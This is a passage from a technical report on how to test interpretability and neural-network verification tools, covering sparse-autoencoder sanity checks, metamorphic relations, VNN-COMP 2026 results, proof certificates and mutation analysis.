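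The 2026 paper then checks whether the model needs the two coordinates that the map found. Accuracy was 98.8% with both removed, compared with 99.1% after removing random pairs. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need them, but not proof, because it may have made up for the loss elsewhere, as language models sometimes do. The researchers also plotted where ordinary inputs lie along the two coordinates. When they tested the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, each input already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. For gender and for the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

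The gender rule can also serve as a known-answer check, because the correct answer is that the model does not follow it. If a search finds a good map for a rule like this, an equally good map for a plausible rule is weak evidence that the model follows that rule.

In an earlier debate about a special case, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping activations can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, and called such results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions does not make an explanation wrong. The new examples partly avoid this objection, because the signal for number is active in normal use and the fault is in connecting it to something unrelated.

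Tighter limits on the map have a drawback, as both papers acknowledge. If Llama stores the carry in a non-linear form, a linear search will miss it or find a substitute. The 2025 paper calls this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and some responded by measuring how much a probe could memorise or by penalising its complexity. The 2026 paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, but with checks like these.

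### Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders split activations into candidate features. The 2026 paper suggests that they might also merge a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output. Their usual quality scores may not reveal this. Heap and colleagues often found similar scores for trained language models and for copies with random weights. They worked with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Their score measured how well a language model could use a feature's description to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

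The random copies kept the mean and variance of the original weights. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance only in that control. This suggests the score depends on a consistent link between words and activations, which a random network preserves. Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Language may already be a mixture of many rare features that random layers pass on, or random layers may create or strengthen such a structure.

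Earlier results were more favourable. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the wider gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models. In a study of chess, autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a word for a concept may be rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in games.

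Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One version gave each feature a random, fixed direction, another used a random, fixed pattern to activate each feature, and a third let the directions change during training within a limit. The scores, where 1 is best, were close to those of fully trained autoencoders.

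| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts in a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is an intervention test, and the partly random autoencoders did no worse on it. But they were not pure noise, because all three versions had their remaining parts trained. The limit in the third version also let each direction turn by up to 37°, which leaves considerable room to learn.

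Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the activations well without finding the right features.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

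Nobody can list all the explanations that pass intervention tests in a large network, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively and searches them in two ways. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The first way starts with circuits that still give the right answer for every test input after the researchers remove the rest of the network. The researchers then interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "true" and "false". The interpretations must be consistent, meaning that the gates' values predict one another as the neurons' activations do.

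For example, suppose one neuron counts the true inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2, and another gives 1 only when both inputs are true. Subtracting twice the second neuron's value from the first's gives XOR. If we treat the first neuron as true at 1 or 2, it is an "or" gate, and the output is "or, but not both", which is consistent with XOR. If we treat it as true only at 2, it is an "and" gate. This interpretation fails because both gates are then false whether no inputs or one input is true, but XOR gives different outputs in those two cases.

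Even with this requirement, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They did not count explanations that differed only by swapping the labels "true" and "false". They also considered only gates that occupy a single neuron, so the full number is probably higher.

The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the search procedure generates 56 such formulas for networks of this depth. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms on the example network and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where the network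 represents each variable. A constructive abstraction must add that information by assigning each variable its own part of the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Teaching a network several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

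These networks are tiny, and language models may behave differently. But one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

### Whether several explanations can be right

Explanations that pass the tests but disagree with each other are not necessarily wrong. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A network may also contain redundant parts that do the same job. In Méloux and colleagues' account of the debate about illusions, Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation that lets people predict and control a network is useful even if other explanations exist.

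This defence works best when the rival explanations agree about everything the user plans to do. Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts, comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Two explanations that place a variable in different neurons may agree on every swap a tester has tried, but lead an engineer to edit different parts of the network. As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also suggest requiring it to pass several different kinds of test.

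Redundancy cannot justify the perfect scores on untrained networks, because the map itself produces those scores. The carry in Llama is a harder case, because the explanation does give control over the answer. Editing two coordinates changes the answer from 91 to 81, but the model still adds correctly 98.8% of the time when the same coordinates are removed to stop it from carrying.

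## Verifiers that are consistently wrong

A verifier's answer is either true or false, whereas people can disagree about whether an explanation of a network is right. A single counterexample proves a "verified" answer wrong. When nobody can find one, testers often check relations between the verifier's answers instead.

### Relations that useless verifiers satisfy

Some relations require a verifier to give the same answer when the same question is written differently. Renumbering a network's neurons, described earlier, must not turn "verified" into "falsified", and neither must renaming a program's variables or replacing a network with another that computes the same function. In their report on this year's competition for verifiers, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites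 a network as an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to verify.

Another relation concerns the size of the input region. If a property holds for all changes of up to 0.2, it also holds for all changes of up to 0.1, so a verifier that returns "verified" for the larger region must not return "falsified" for the smaller one. As before, a result of "unknown" does not violate the relation.

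A verifier that always gives the same answer, whether "unknown", "verified" or "falsified", satisfies every metamorphic relation. But the region relation excludes a verifier that swaps "verified" and "falsified". If a property is true for changes of up to 0.1 and false for changes of up to 0.2, that verifier reports the larger region as verified and the smaller one as falsified.

A tester can expose a verifier that always returns "falsified" by asking it for a counterexample. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is useless but sound, because it never verifies anything. A tester needs a property known to be false to catch a verifier that always returns "verified".

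### Doubling and halving the safe radius

Some wrong verifiers give different answers to different questions and still satisfy every relation. Suppose a classifier computes the score x₁ + 2x₂ and labels an input "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. The input (0.6, 0.15) has a score of 0.9. Changing each feature by up to ε lowers the score by at most 3ε, so the label stays "yes" for any ε below 0.30.

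The true safe radius is 0.30, but one tool reports 0.60 and another reports 0.15. Each returns "verified" for any radius below the one it reports and "unknown" for larger ones. Renumbering the features does not affect either report. Both tools also satisfy the region relation, because a radius below the reported limit stays below it when it shrinks. If a tester multiplies the inputs by 10 and divides the weights by 10, the true radius becomes 3.0 and the tools report 6.0 and 1.5, as equivariance requires.

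One counterexample at distance 0.40 shows that the tool that doubles is wrong. Lowering both features by 0.40 gives (0.2, −0.25), where the score is −0.3 and the label is "no". A tester who knew only of a counterexample at distance 0.70 could not show this, because the tool's output does not cover changes that large.

No counterexample can refute the tool that halves, because everything it reports as verified is true. Its weakness shows only when it fails to verify a property known to be true. For example, it fails to verify a radius of 0.25, even though the score within that radius never falls below 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Testing a radius of 0.10 would not reveal the weakness, because the tool verifies that radius correctly.

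Real verifiers can lose precision in much the same way. Suppose a network computes the same score in two steps, first h₁ = 2.5x₁ + 2x₂ and h₂ = 1.5x₁, then h₁ − h₂. A simple verifier might compute the lowest possible h₁ and the highest possible h₂ separately, ignoring that both depend on x₁, which cannot be low and high at once. The verifier then allows for a fall of 6ε instead of 3ε and finds a safe radius of 0.15. If the network computed the score in one step, the same verifier would find 0.30. A stricter relation that required identical answers for equivalent networks would reveal the difference, but it would also flag any sound verifier that ran out of time on the harder version.

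### Fusing formulas for SMT solvers

Testers therefore need properties with known answers, both true and false, that are hard enough to challenge a good tool. They can make these by combining easier problems whose answers are known. *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) does this for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. Some verifiers similarly express the question of whether any input breaks a property as a formula, and report "verified" if the formula is unsatisfiable.

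Take the formula "x > 0 and x > 1", which x = 2 satisfies, and the formula "y < 0 and y < 1", which y = −1 satisfies. Semantic fusion introduces a new variable z, intended to equal x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some occurrences of y with z − x. One possible result is

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1.

Setting z to 2 + (−1) = 1 satisfies all four conditions, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

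Unsatisfiable formulas need an extra step. Replacing the second x in "x > 0 and x < 0" gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which is true when x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. Winterer and colleagues therefore add the condition z = x + y, which makes z − y equal to x again. They also join the two formulas with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to show that both are unsatisfiable.

In four months of 2019, their tool generated about 800 million formulas from 75,097 starting formulas (46,760 satisfiable and 28,337 unsatisfiable). They reported 57 bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two widely used solvers, and the developers confirmed 45. Of the confirmed bugs, 29 were wrong answers and most of the others were crashes. Joining the starting formulas without replacing variables reproduced only 5 of 50 bugs.

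A solver that always answered "satisfiable", or always answered "unsatisfiable", would fail these tests, because they include both kinds of formula. One that always answered "unknown" would pass if the tester ignored that answer, as Winterer and colleagues allow.

The known answers also depend on the solvers. Winterer and colleagues sorted the starting formulas with Z3 and cross-checked them with CVC4, so a formula that both solvers got wrong would have been mislabeled. But fusion can still reveal an error that the two solvers share. Both answered "satisfiable" for one unsatisfiable fused formula, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

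### Interrogation testing of program analysers

*Interrogation Testing of Program Analyzers for Soundness and Precision Issues* (Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues, 2024) tested tools that check assertions in C and C++ programs. An assertion is a condition that must hold whenever a run reaches a certain line. An assumption makes the analyser ignore any run in which a given condition fails. Strengthening an assumption leaves fewer runs to consider, so it must not make a passing assertion fail, and weakening one must not make a failing assertion pass.

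One test program for the analyser CBMC contained an assertion that fails whenever a run reaches it. Two assumptions before it both required 1 < z, and the second also required k ≤ 1. CBMC correctly reported the failure, but weakening the second assumption to "1 ≤ z and k ≤ 1" made it report none. It had treated the new condition as z = 1, which contradicts the first assumption, so it classed the assertion as unreachable.

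The tool Sherlock stores an analyser's earlier answers and uses them to build further tests, making up to 32 changes at a time. For example, once the analyser has verified an assertion, Sherlock can turn it into an assumption, which should not affect any other result. Starting from 4,500 programs, Sherlock found 24 issues in eight analysers, and developers confirmed 23 of them. In 16 cases an analyser had missed an assertion that could fail, and in six it had raised a false alarm.

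Sherlock is good at finding contradictions in an analyser's reports, but all of its expected answers depend on what the analyser reported earlier. An analyser that never reports a failing assertion satisfies all eight of Sherlock's relations, because its list of failures is empty before and after every change. An analyser that reports every assertion as failing also passes.

Fleischmann, Kaindlstorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Based Test Oracles for Program Analyzers*, filled this gap by building C programs from logical constraints. The satisfiability of the constraints determines whether a program is safe, regardless of what the analyser reports. An analyser that called every program safe would therefore fail on the first unsafe one. Their tool found 30 issues in 11 analysers.

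### Networks with hidden counterexamples

A tester can plant a counterexample in a neural network during training. But most verifiers begin with an attack, a quick search that repeatedly makes small changes to the input to push it towards a different label. If the attack finds the counterexample, the verifier returns "falsified" without running its code for proving properties, so the test can't reveal bugs in that code.

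The networks in *SoundnessBench* are designed to hide counterexamples from this search. For each chosen input, the researchers picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it by a narrow margin, while training it to resist attacks in the rest of the region. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. The researchers also included ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false.

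Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, falsely verified properties of networks that average blocks of neighbouring values. Both relied on a software library that assumed each block starts where the previous one ends, which was not true of these networks. Someone comparing the two could easily have missed the bug, because both used the faulty code. On three networks, a 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, falsely verified 29 of the 30 properties with hidden counterexamples. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

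These networks would not expose the tool that halves the safe radius. It might verify very few of the ordinary instances, but nobody knows how many of those are true, because the attacks' failure to find counterexamples does not prove that none exist.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers took part in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and received none for "unknown". When tools disagreed, the one that answered "falsified" had to supply a valid counterexample. Under these rules, guessing "verified" gains points on average only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are not refuted.

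The SAT ReLU benchmark includes both properties known to hold and properties known to be violated. Its author generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a small network, so that some input violates the property exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The table gives the results for five of the tools. A penalty means a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample.

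| Tool | True properties verified (of 50) | False properties falsified (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |

NNV resembles the tool that halves the radius. It returned no false results here, and its weakness showed only on the properties known to be true.

The competition also included a new version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the previous year's version had a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "verified" would have been wrong on all of them. In 2026, five tools each verified 14 of the 60 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples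 and received eight penalties.

Most of the other benchmarks have no known answers, so a tool can score points for a false claim. A tool called ACT answered "verified" for all 200 properties in one set about vision transformers and got full marks. The next best tool verified 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. ACT may be right, but up to 77 of its answers have no support from another verifier. In 2023, Marabou also answered "verified" for every property in a vision transformer benchmark, and its answers later turned out to be unsound.

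SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and returns "verified" if none of the outputs it finds comes close enough to breaking the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the search could miss a counterexample. SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks, but on a third, two penalties cancelled the points from 19 correct answers.

We can estimate from the published results how a tool that always answered "verified" would have scored. It would have got full marks on four benchmarks where no tool found a valid counterexample, 73 out of 100 on one where the tools found only one, and 4 out of 100 on one where they found six. It would have scored zero on the rest, because a benchmark's score cannot be negative. Its total of about 477 would have put it ahead of two of the thirteen entrants, SobolBox and Agate. The winner, α,β-CROWN,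 scored 2,344.

Vibecheck came second in the main track, with 2,279 points and no penalties. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The competition tests a verifier's answers the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so it leaves the same claims unchecked in both cases.

### Certificates for single answers

A certificate is evidence that lets someone check an answer without trusting the tool that produced it. Like the program checkers described earlier, a certificate is used to check one answer at a time.

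The certificate for "falsified" is a counterexample, and even running the network on it requires care with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the region. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise other tools.

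For "verified", the certificate is a proof that no counterexample exists. Consider the earlier classifier with a radius of 0.25. A counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

x₁ ≥ 0.35, x₂ ≥ −0.10, and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0.

Adding the first condition to twice the second gives x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0.15, which contradicts the third. The multipliers 1 and 2 therefore prove that the conditions have no solution. Finding suitable multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

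Most networks are not linear, so a proof has to divide the problem into cases. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier considers these two cases separately, then divides each again for another neuron, which produces a tree. Each branch ends when the remaining linear conditions contradict each other. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the proof copies this tree and attaches a list of multipliers to the end of each branch. The verifier may also have deduced tighter limits on some neurons. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), the proof records each of these limits with its own multipliers.

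In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced this method, the checker first confirms that the proof starts from the right network and property. It then goes through the tree, checking that every division covers all the cases, every deduced limit follows from a permitted rule, and every branch ends in a contradiction. One reason for checking is that rounding errors can make a verifier wrongly report "verified", even if its method is sound in theory.

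The checker may have bugs too, but it is much smaller than a verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving a modern verifier correct is usually impractical because its code is complex and optimised for speed, whereas proving a checker correct is feasible. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have written a checker for neural-network proofs and proved it correct in the same programming language. It also warns that an attacker could exploit verifier bugs that ordinary tests may not reveal.

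The main drawback is the size of the proofs. A counterexample is a single input, however large the network, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A proof that had to split on each of 20 neurons in every branch would have 2²⁰ branches, just over a million.

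Proof production also has to be built into each verifier, and many lack it. The organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring proofs for "verified" answers as a longer-term goal. Such a rule would settle the question about ACT's 200 answers. It would also exclude the tool that doubles the safe radius, because no proof exists for its false claim about a radius of 0.40. The tool that halves the radius could prove everything it reports as verified, so testers would still need properties known to be true to measure how much it misses.

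### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof shows that the property holds as written, which may not be what the user meant. Suppose an engineer mistypes the limits of a region and asks about all inputs with x₁ above 0.5 and below 0.4. There are no such inputs, so any statement about all of them is true, and a sound verifier can prove that the network labels them all "yes". The verifier is right here because the contradiction is in the engineer's question, whereas CBMC introduced a contradiction itself when it treated 1 < z as if it came with z = 1.

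The same problem arises in model checking, which tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a property. An engineer might check that every request eventually receives a reply. If a design error prevents requests from occurring, the property holds vacuously, much as the relation about different top features almost never applied to LIME.

Vacuity detection looks for parts of a property that don't affect the result. The model checker replaces one part with something harder to satisfy and checks the new property. In this example, it replaces "receives a reply" with a condition that is never true. The new property can hold only if there are no requests, so if the model checker verifies it, the original result was vacuous. If the model checker falsifies the new property, it can show the engineer a run that contains a request. Researchers have developed versions of this check for several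 formal languages. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) presents one for a language in which properties can refer to alternative futures.

For a neural network, the check replaces "the label stays the same" with a condition that no output can satisfy. Any input in the region is then a counterexample, so a correct verifier should find one easily unless the region is empty. The check also exposes a verifier that always answers "verified", because the tester can pick an input from the region and so knows that the right answer is "falsified".

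The tester can also remove the limit on the region. If the label stays the same for every possible input, the limit made no difference. This would happen with a classifier that gives every picture the same label, which is perfectly robust but has no practical use.

Vacuity detection catches only some wrong properties, because a property can be wrong without being vacuous. Suppose an engineer wants to allow each pixel to change by 3% of the brightness scale and enters a limit of 0.03, but the network expects brightness values from 0 to 255. The region is not empty, and a larger region could contain a counterexample, so neither check detects the mistake. But image files usually store brightness in whole numbers, so the only stored picture in the region is the original, and the proof does not cover the changes the engineer had in mind.

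## Measuring what a set of relations lets through

The wrong tools so far in this report were derived with algebra or found when somebody noticed a failure. Mutation analysis is a more routine way to find what a set of tests misses. A tester takes a program that seems correct, makes many copies with a small fault in each, and counts how many the tests catch.

### Planting faults in a correct program

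Software engineers call each faulty copy a mutant. A tool usually makes them with small edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a function call. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Some edits never change the output, so no test could catch the resulting mutants, and testers try to leave these "equivalent mutants" out of the count.

Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2025) give the example of a program that computes the distance between two whole numbers. It returns x − y if x is larger and y − x otherwise. A mutant returns y − x + 1 in the second case. Swapping the inputs should not change the distance, but the mutant returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so it violates this relation. Adding the same number to both inputs should not change the distance either. The mutant satisfies this relation despite the fault, because both runs take the same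 branch. For example, it returns 2 for both (2, 3) and (3, 4).

Now suppose the extra 1 is in both branches. The program always returns the distance plus 1, and it satisfies both relations. A mutation tool that makes one edit at a time would not produce this version from the original code, so even a perfect mutation score would not show that the relations miss it. A third relation catches the fault by requiring that, for three numbers in increasing order, the two shorter distances add up to the longest. For 1, 2 and 4, the faulty program returns 2 and 3 for the shorter distances, which add up to 5, but it returns 4 for the longest. A program that doubles every distance still satisfies all three relations. Ruling it out requires a known answer, such as a distance of 1 between 0 and 1.

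### How close relations come to an oracle

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) provide the main evidence that a few relations can catch nearly as many faults as an oracle, in *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?* They asked students who had never used metamorphic testing to write relations for five Java programs. After three hours of training, each student worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program. Together the students found 99 valid relations, and their trainers discarded 11 invalid ones. The relations exposed three real faults in the original code of two programs. The researchers fixed these faults before planting their own.

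They then made 4,733 mutants, each with a single fault, and compared three ways of catching them, using up to 1,000 test inputs each time. The weakest method detected only crashes. The strongest used the original program as an oracle and compared its outputs with the mutant's. The third checked the students' relations. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the first two methods the relations closed. For example, if crashes revealed 100 mutants, the oracle 200 and the relations 190, the relations would close 90% of the gap.

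| Program | Mutants | Relations | Gap closed by all relations | Average number needed to close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 96% | 5 |
| Simplifying a finite-state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 103% | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 102% | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 118% | 3 |
| Covering a set with subsets | 258 | 18 | 100% | 6 |

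Some figures exceed 100% because the relations and the oracle used partly different inputs. Of the 99 relations, 19 each closed at least 90% of the gap on its own, while 14 closed less than 10%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that three to six diverse relations are enough, but the numbers in the last column are averages over arbitrary selections. They tested diversity separately by having four people with experience of metamorphic testing sort the relations into groups of similar ones, then comparing selections from different groups with random selections. In 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program, the diverse selections caught significantly more mutants and gave significantly more consistent results. Diversity therefore helps, though the average gain was not significant for two of the programs when the researchers pooled all four people's groupings.

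### Why accidental faults are an easier test

Liu and colleagues explain their result with the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a faulty program is usually close to the correct one. They imagine a program that should compute one polynomial but computes another. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a handful of arbitrary inputs will almost certainly reveal the difference.

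That argument treats each known input-output pair as a relation, which makes relations look stronger than they are. Suppose a program should return x³ but returns 2x³. A known answer at any input except 0 exposes the fault, but the relation f(−x) = −f(x) cannot, because 2x³ satisfies it at every input.

The hypothesis also concerns how faults arise, whereas a user needs to know which faults remain. If someone trains a probe to obey a set of relations, or keeps revising a tool until it passes, the process discards every version that the relations catch. The final version is either correct or wrong in a way the relations miss. Relations that catch 99 of 100 random mutants may not help here if the hundredth doubles every score, because that is the mutant that remains.

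### Mutants that break no listed property

Planting larger and more meaningful faults makes mutation analysis more demanding. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant faults that change a program's scientific behaviour. One fault raises a noise setting from 0.0001 to 0.1, and another stops a training process after 5 steps instead of 1,000. Only 15 of their 292 mutants matched any of the 1,250 that a standard tool made from the same 12 programs.

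They sort edits into four classes by their effect. Some edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged, some produce an invalid program, and some break one of five listed properties, such as the conservation of a quantity. The remaining edits produce mutants that behave differently from the original but break none of the listed properties. If the listed properties are a tester's relations, these mutants are degenerate solutions. Adding a property can remove mutants from this class but never add any, just as adding a relation can never enlarge the passing set.

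A real defect in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, belongs to this class. In older versions, a generator of random numbers between 0 and 1 always set the last binary digit to zero. The numbers still had the right average, range and distribution, so the faulty version passed all three checks. About half of the numbers should have ended in 1, so counting those that did exposes the fault.

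The semantic mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that a group of relations catches. Across 60 combinations of program and property, it averaged 0.104 and was zero in 45 of them. The average was 0.275 when the relations concerned the property that the mutants were meant to break, and 0.061 otherwise. The study met none of its four preregistered thresholds and used only very small programs. It is good evidence that plausible faults can pass a reasonable set of relations, but not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

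Li and colleagues also found that a mutation score can be a poor guide to whether relations catch real faults. One group of relations caught all 30 real defects, while some weakened versions of the group with similar mutation scores missed them. The researchers had chosen defects that a relation could detect, so the perfect result does not show how many real faults relations catch in general.

The tolerance also affects which programs pass. In one test, a neural network was supposed to return exactly 0 at a boundary and returned about 0.0005. The researchers considered the network sound, since its training encouraged the boundary value but did not enforce it. The network fails with a tolerance of 0.0001. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 lets it pass, along with any faulty program that has an error of the same size.

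### Coverage and derived relations

Mutation analysis is slow because the tester has to build and run every mutant. Ba and colleagues propose a faster measure, metamorphic coverage. For each pair of related inputs, it counts the code that runs for one input and not for the other. In the distance example, swapping the inputs covers both lines that return a result, while adding a constant to both inputs covers nothing. The researchers applied the measure to five existing methods for testing databases, compilers and SMT solvers. The covered code overlapped with the fixes for 50 of the 64 bugs those methods had found, and measuring coverage took 359 times less time than mutation testing.

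Metamorphic coverage can warn testers of some degenerate solutions. If an attribution tool doubles its scores in a final line that runs every time, that line never counts as covered, so the tester knows that no pair of runs has isolated it. But the distance program with an extra 1 in both branches gets full coverage from the swap test, because each faulty line runs for only one of the two inputs. Ba and colleagues caution that full coverage does not mean thorough testing, and that relations can expose faults in code that the measure leaves out.

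A third approach is to work out in advance which faults a relation must miss. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the team behind the semantic mutation score, attempts this. It derives relations from the mathematical structure of a family of programs, including the scaling relation f(λx) = λf(x) for positive λ. A program that returns the midpoint (a + b)/2 satisfies this relation, but so do mutants that return (a − b)/2 or 2(a + b). *NOETHER* predicted that the relation would catch almost none of a standard tool's mutants, and it caught 2 of 44. Both were in a program that computes the length of a hypotenuse, and one replaced a square root with the constant 1, which does not scale with the inputs.

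*NOETHER* also compares its own relations with a set from a language model and a set from earlier research, using a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. None of the three sets caught any of five mutants with a sign error, because a classifier with reversed outputs still gives the same answer when a shape rotates. The paper identifies the missing check as a comparison with correct labels, which is a known-answer check.

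The team had also conjectured that its method could derive every relation the mathematical structure can express, but then disproved this with two examples from nuclear reactor simulation. In one, inserting two groups of control rods together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The method can therefore predict some blind spots, but it does not guarantee a characterising set.

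### Testing the suite on deliberately wrong tools

A tester can combine these ideas into a procedure for analysis tools. The version proposed below takes its parts from the papers above and applies them to the incorrect tools from earlier sections.

1. Make wrong tools by distorting the output of the tool under test, and add a few that ignore the model altogether.
2. Run every relation on every wrong tool, and record which tools pass them all.
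3. For each survivor, add a relation or known-answer check that it fails and that every correct tool must pass.
4. Repeat with new wrong tools that someone has designed to pass the larger suite.

The procedure does not need a correct tool. A tool and a copy that doubles its scores cannot both be right unless every score is zero, so if both pass the suite, passing is no reason to trust one over the other. The procedure also takes little compute, because the tester can store the tool's outputs and then double, flip or displace them without running the tool again.

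The table shows the procedure for a heat-map tool applied to an image classifier that treats all positions alike. The procedure starts with six wrong tools. One returns the same uniform map for every model, and another returns fresh random noise. The next three respectively double the scores, reverse their signs, and shift the map by five pixels. The sixth adds a fixed amount to one corner pixel and then averages over all shifts, which spreads the error evenly across the image.

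| Suite | Wrong tools that survive |
|---|---|
| Run the tool twice, shift the image, randomise the model's weights | Doubled, flipped, displaced, averaged |
| Add completeness | Displaced |
| Add a model that returns the brightness of one pixel | None of the six |

The fourth step is then to try a wrong tool that is harder to catch, such as the one that squares the correct scores and rescales them to the correct total. This tool passes the whole suite. A model that uses only one pixel has only one nonzero score, which squaring and rescaling leave unchanged. A better known-answer check uses a model that returns three times the brightness of one pixel plus the brightness of another. With both pixels white and a black baseline, the correct scores are 3 and 1, while the squaring tool returns 3.6 and 0.4. This check catches all seven wrong tools.

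The same approach works for other kinds of tool. If a tester flips a truth probe's scores, a statement with a known answer exposes the error. If the tester makes a verifier report every "unknown" as "verified", a false property that the original verifier could not settle exposes it. The list of wrong tools that satisfy every relation is more useful than the share caught, because the tester could raise that share by adding wrong tools that are easy to catch.

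New relations can cause false alarms. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for relations in Java programs and scores each candidate on false alarms as well as missed mutants. In its example, a faulty program for powers returns −128 for both (−128)² and (−128)¹. The candidate "lowering the exponent by 1 must change the result" catches this fault, but it would also reject a correct program, since 1² and 1¹ are equal. A better candidate requires that lowering the exponent by 1 divides the result by the base.

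GENMORPH found relations that caught more than 20% of the mutants for 18 of 23 programs. In NOETHER's own comparison, GENMORPH's relations caught 40 of 57 mutants and the derived relations caught 26. This suggests that it helps to choose relations by the faults they catch. But GENMORPH checks for false alarms against the program's current behaviour, so it can turn an existing error into a relation. Ayerdi and colleagues advise checking its relations by hand. For an analysis tool, the tester should prove each new relation from the definition of what the tool should compute.

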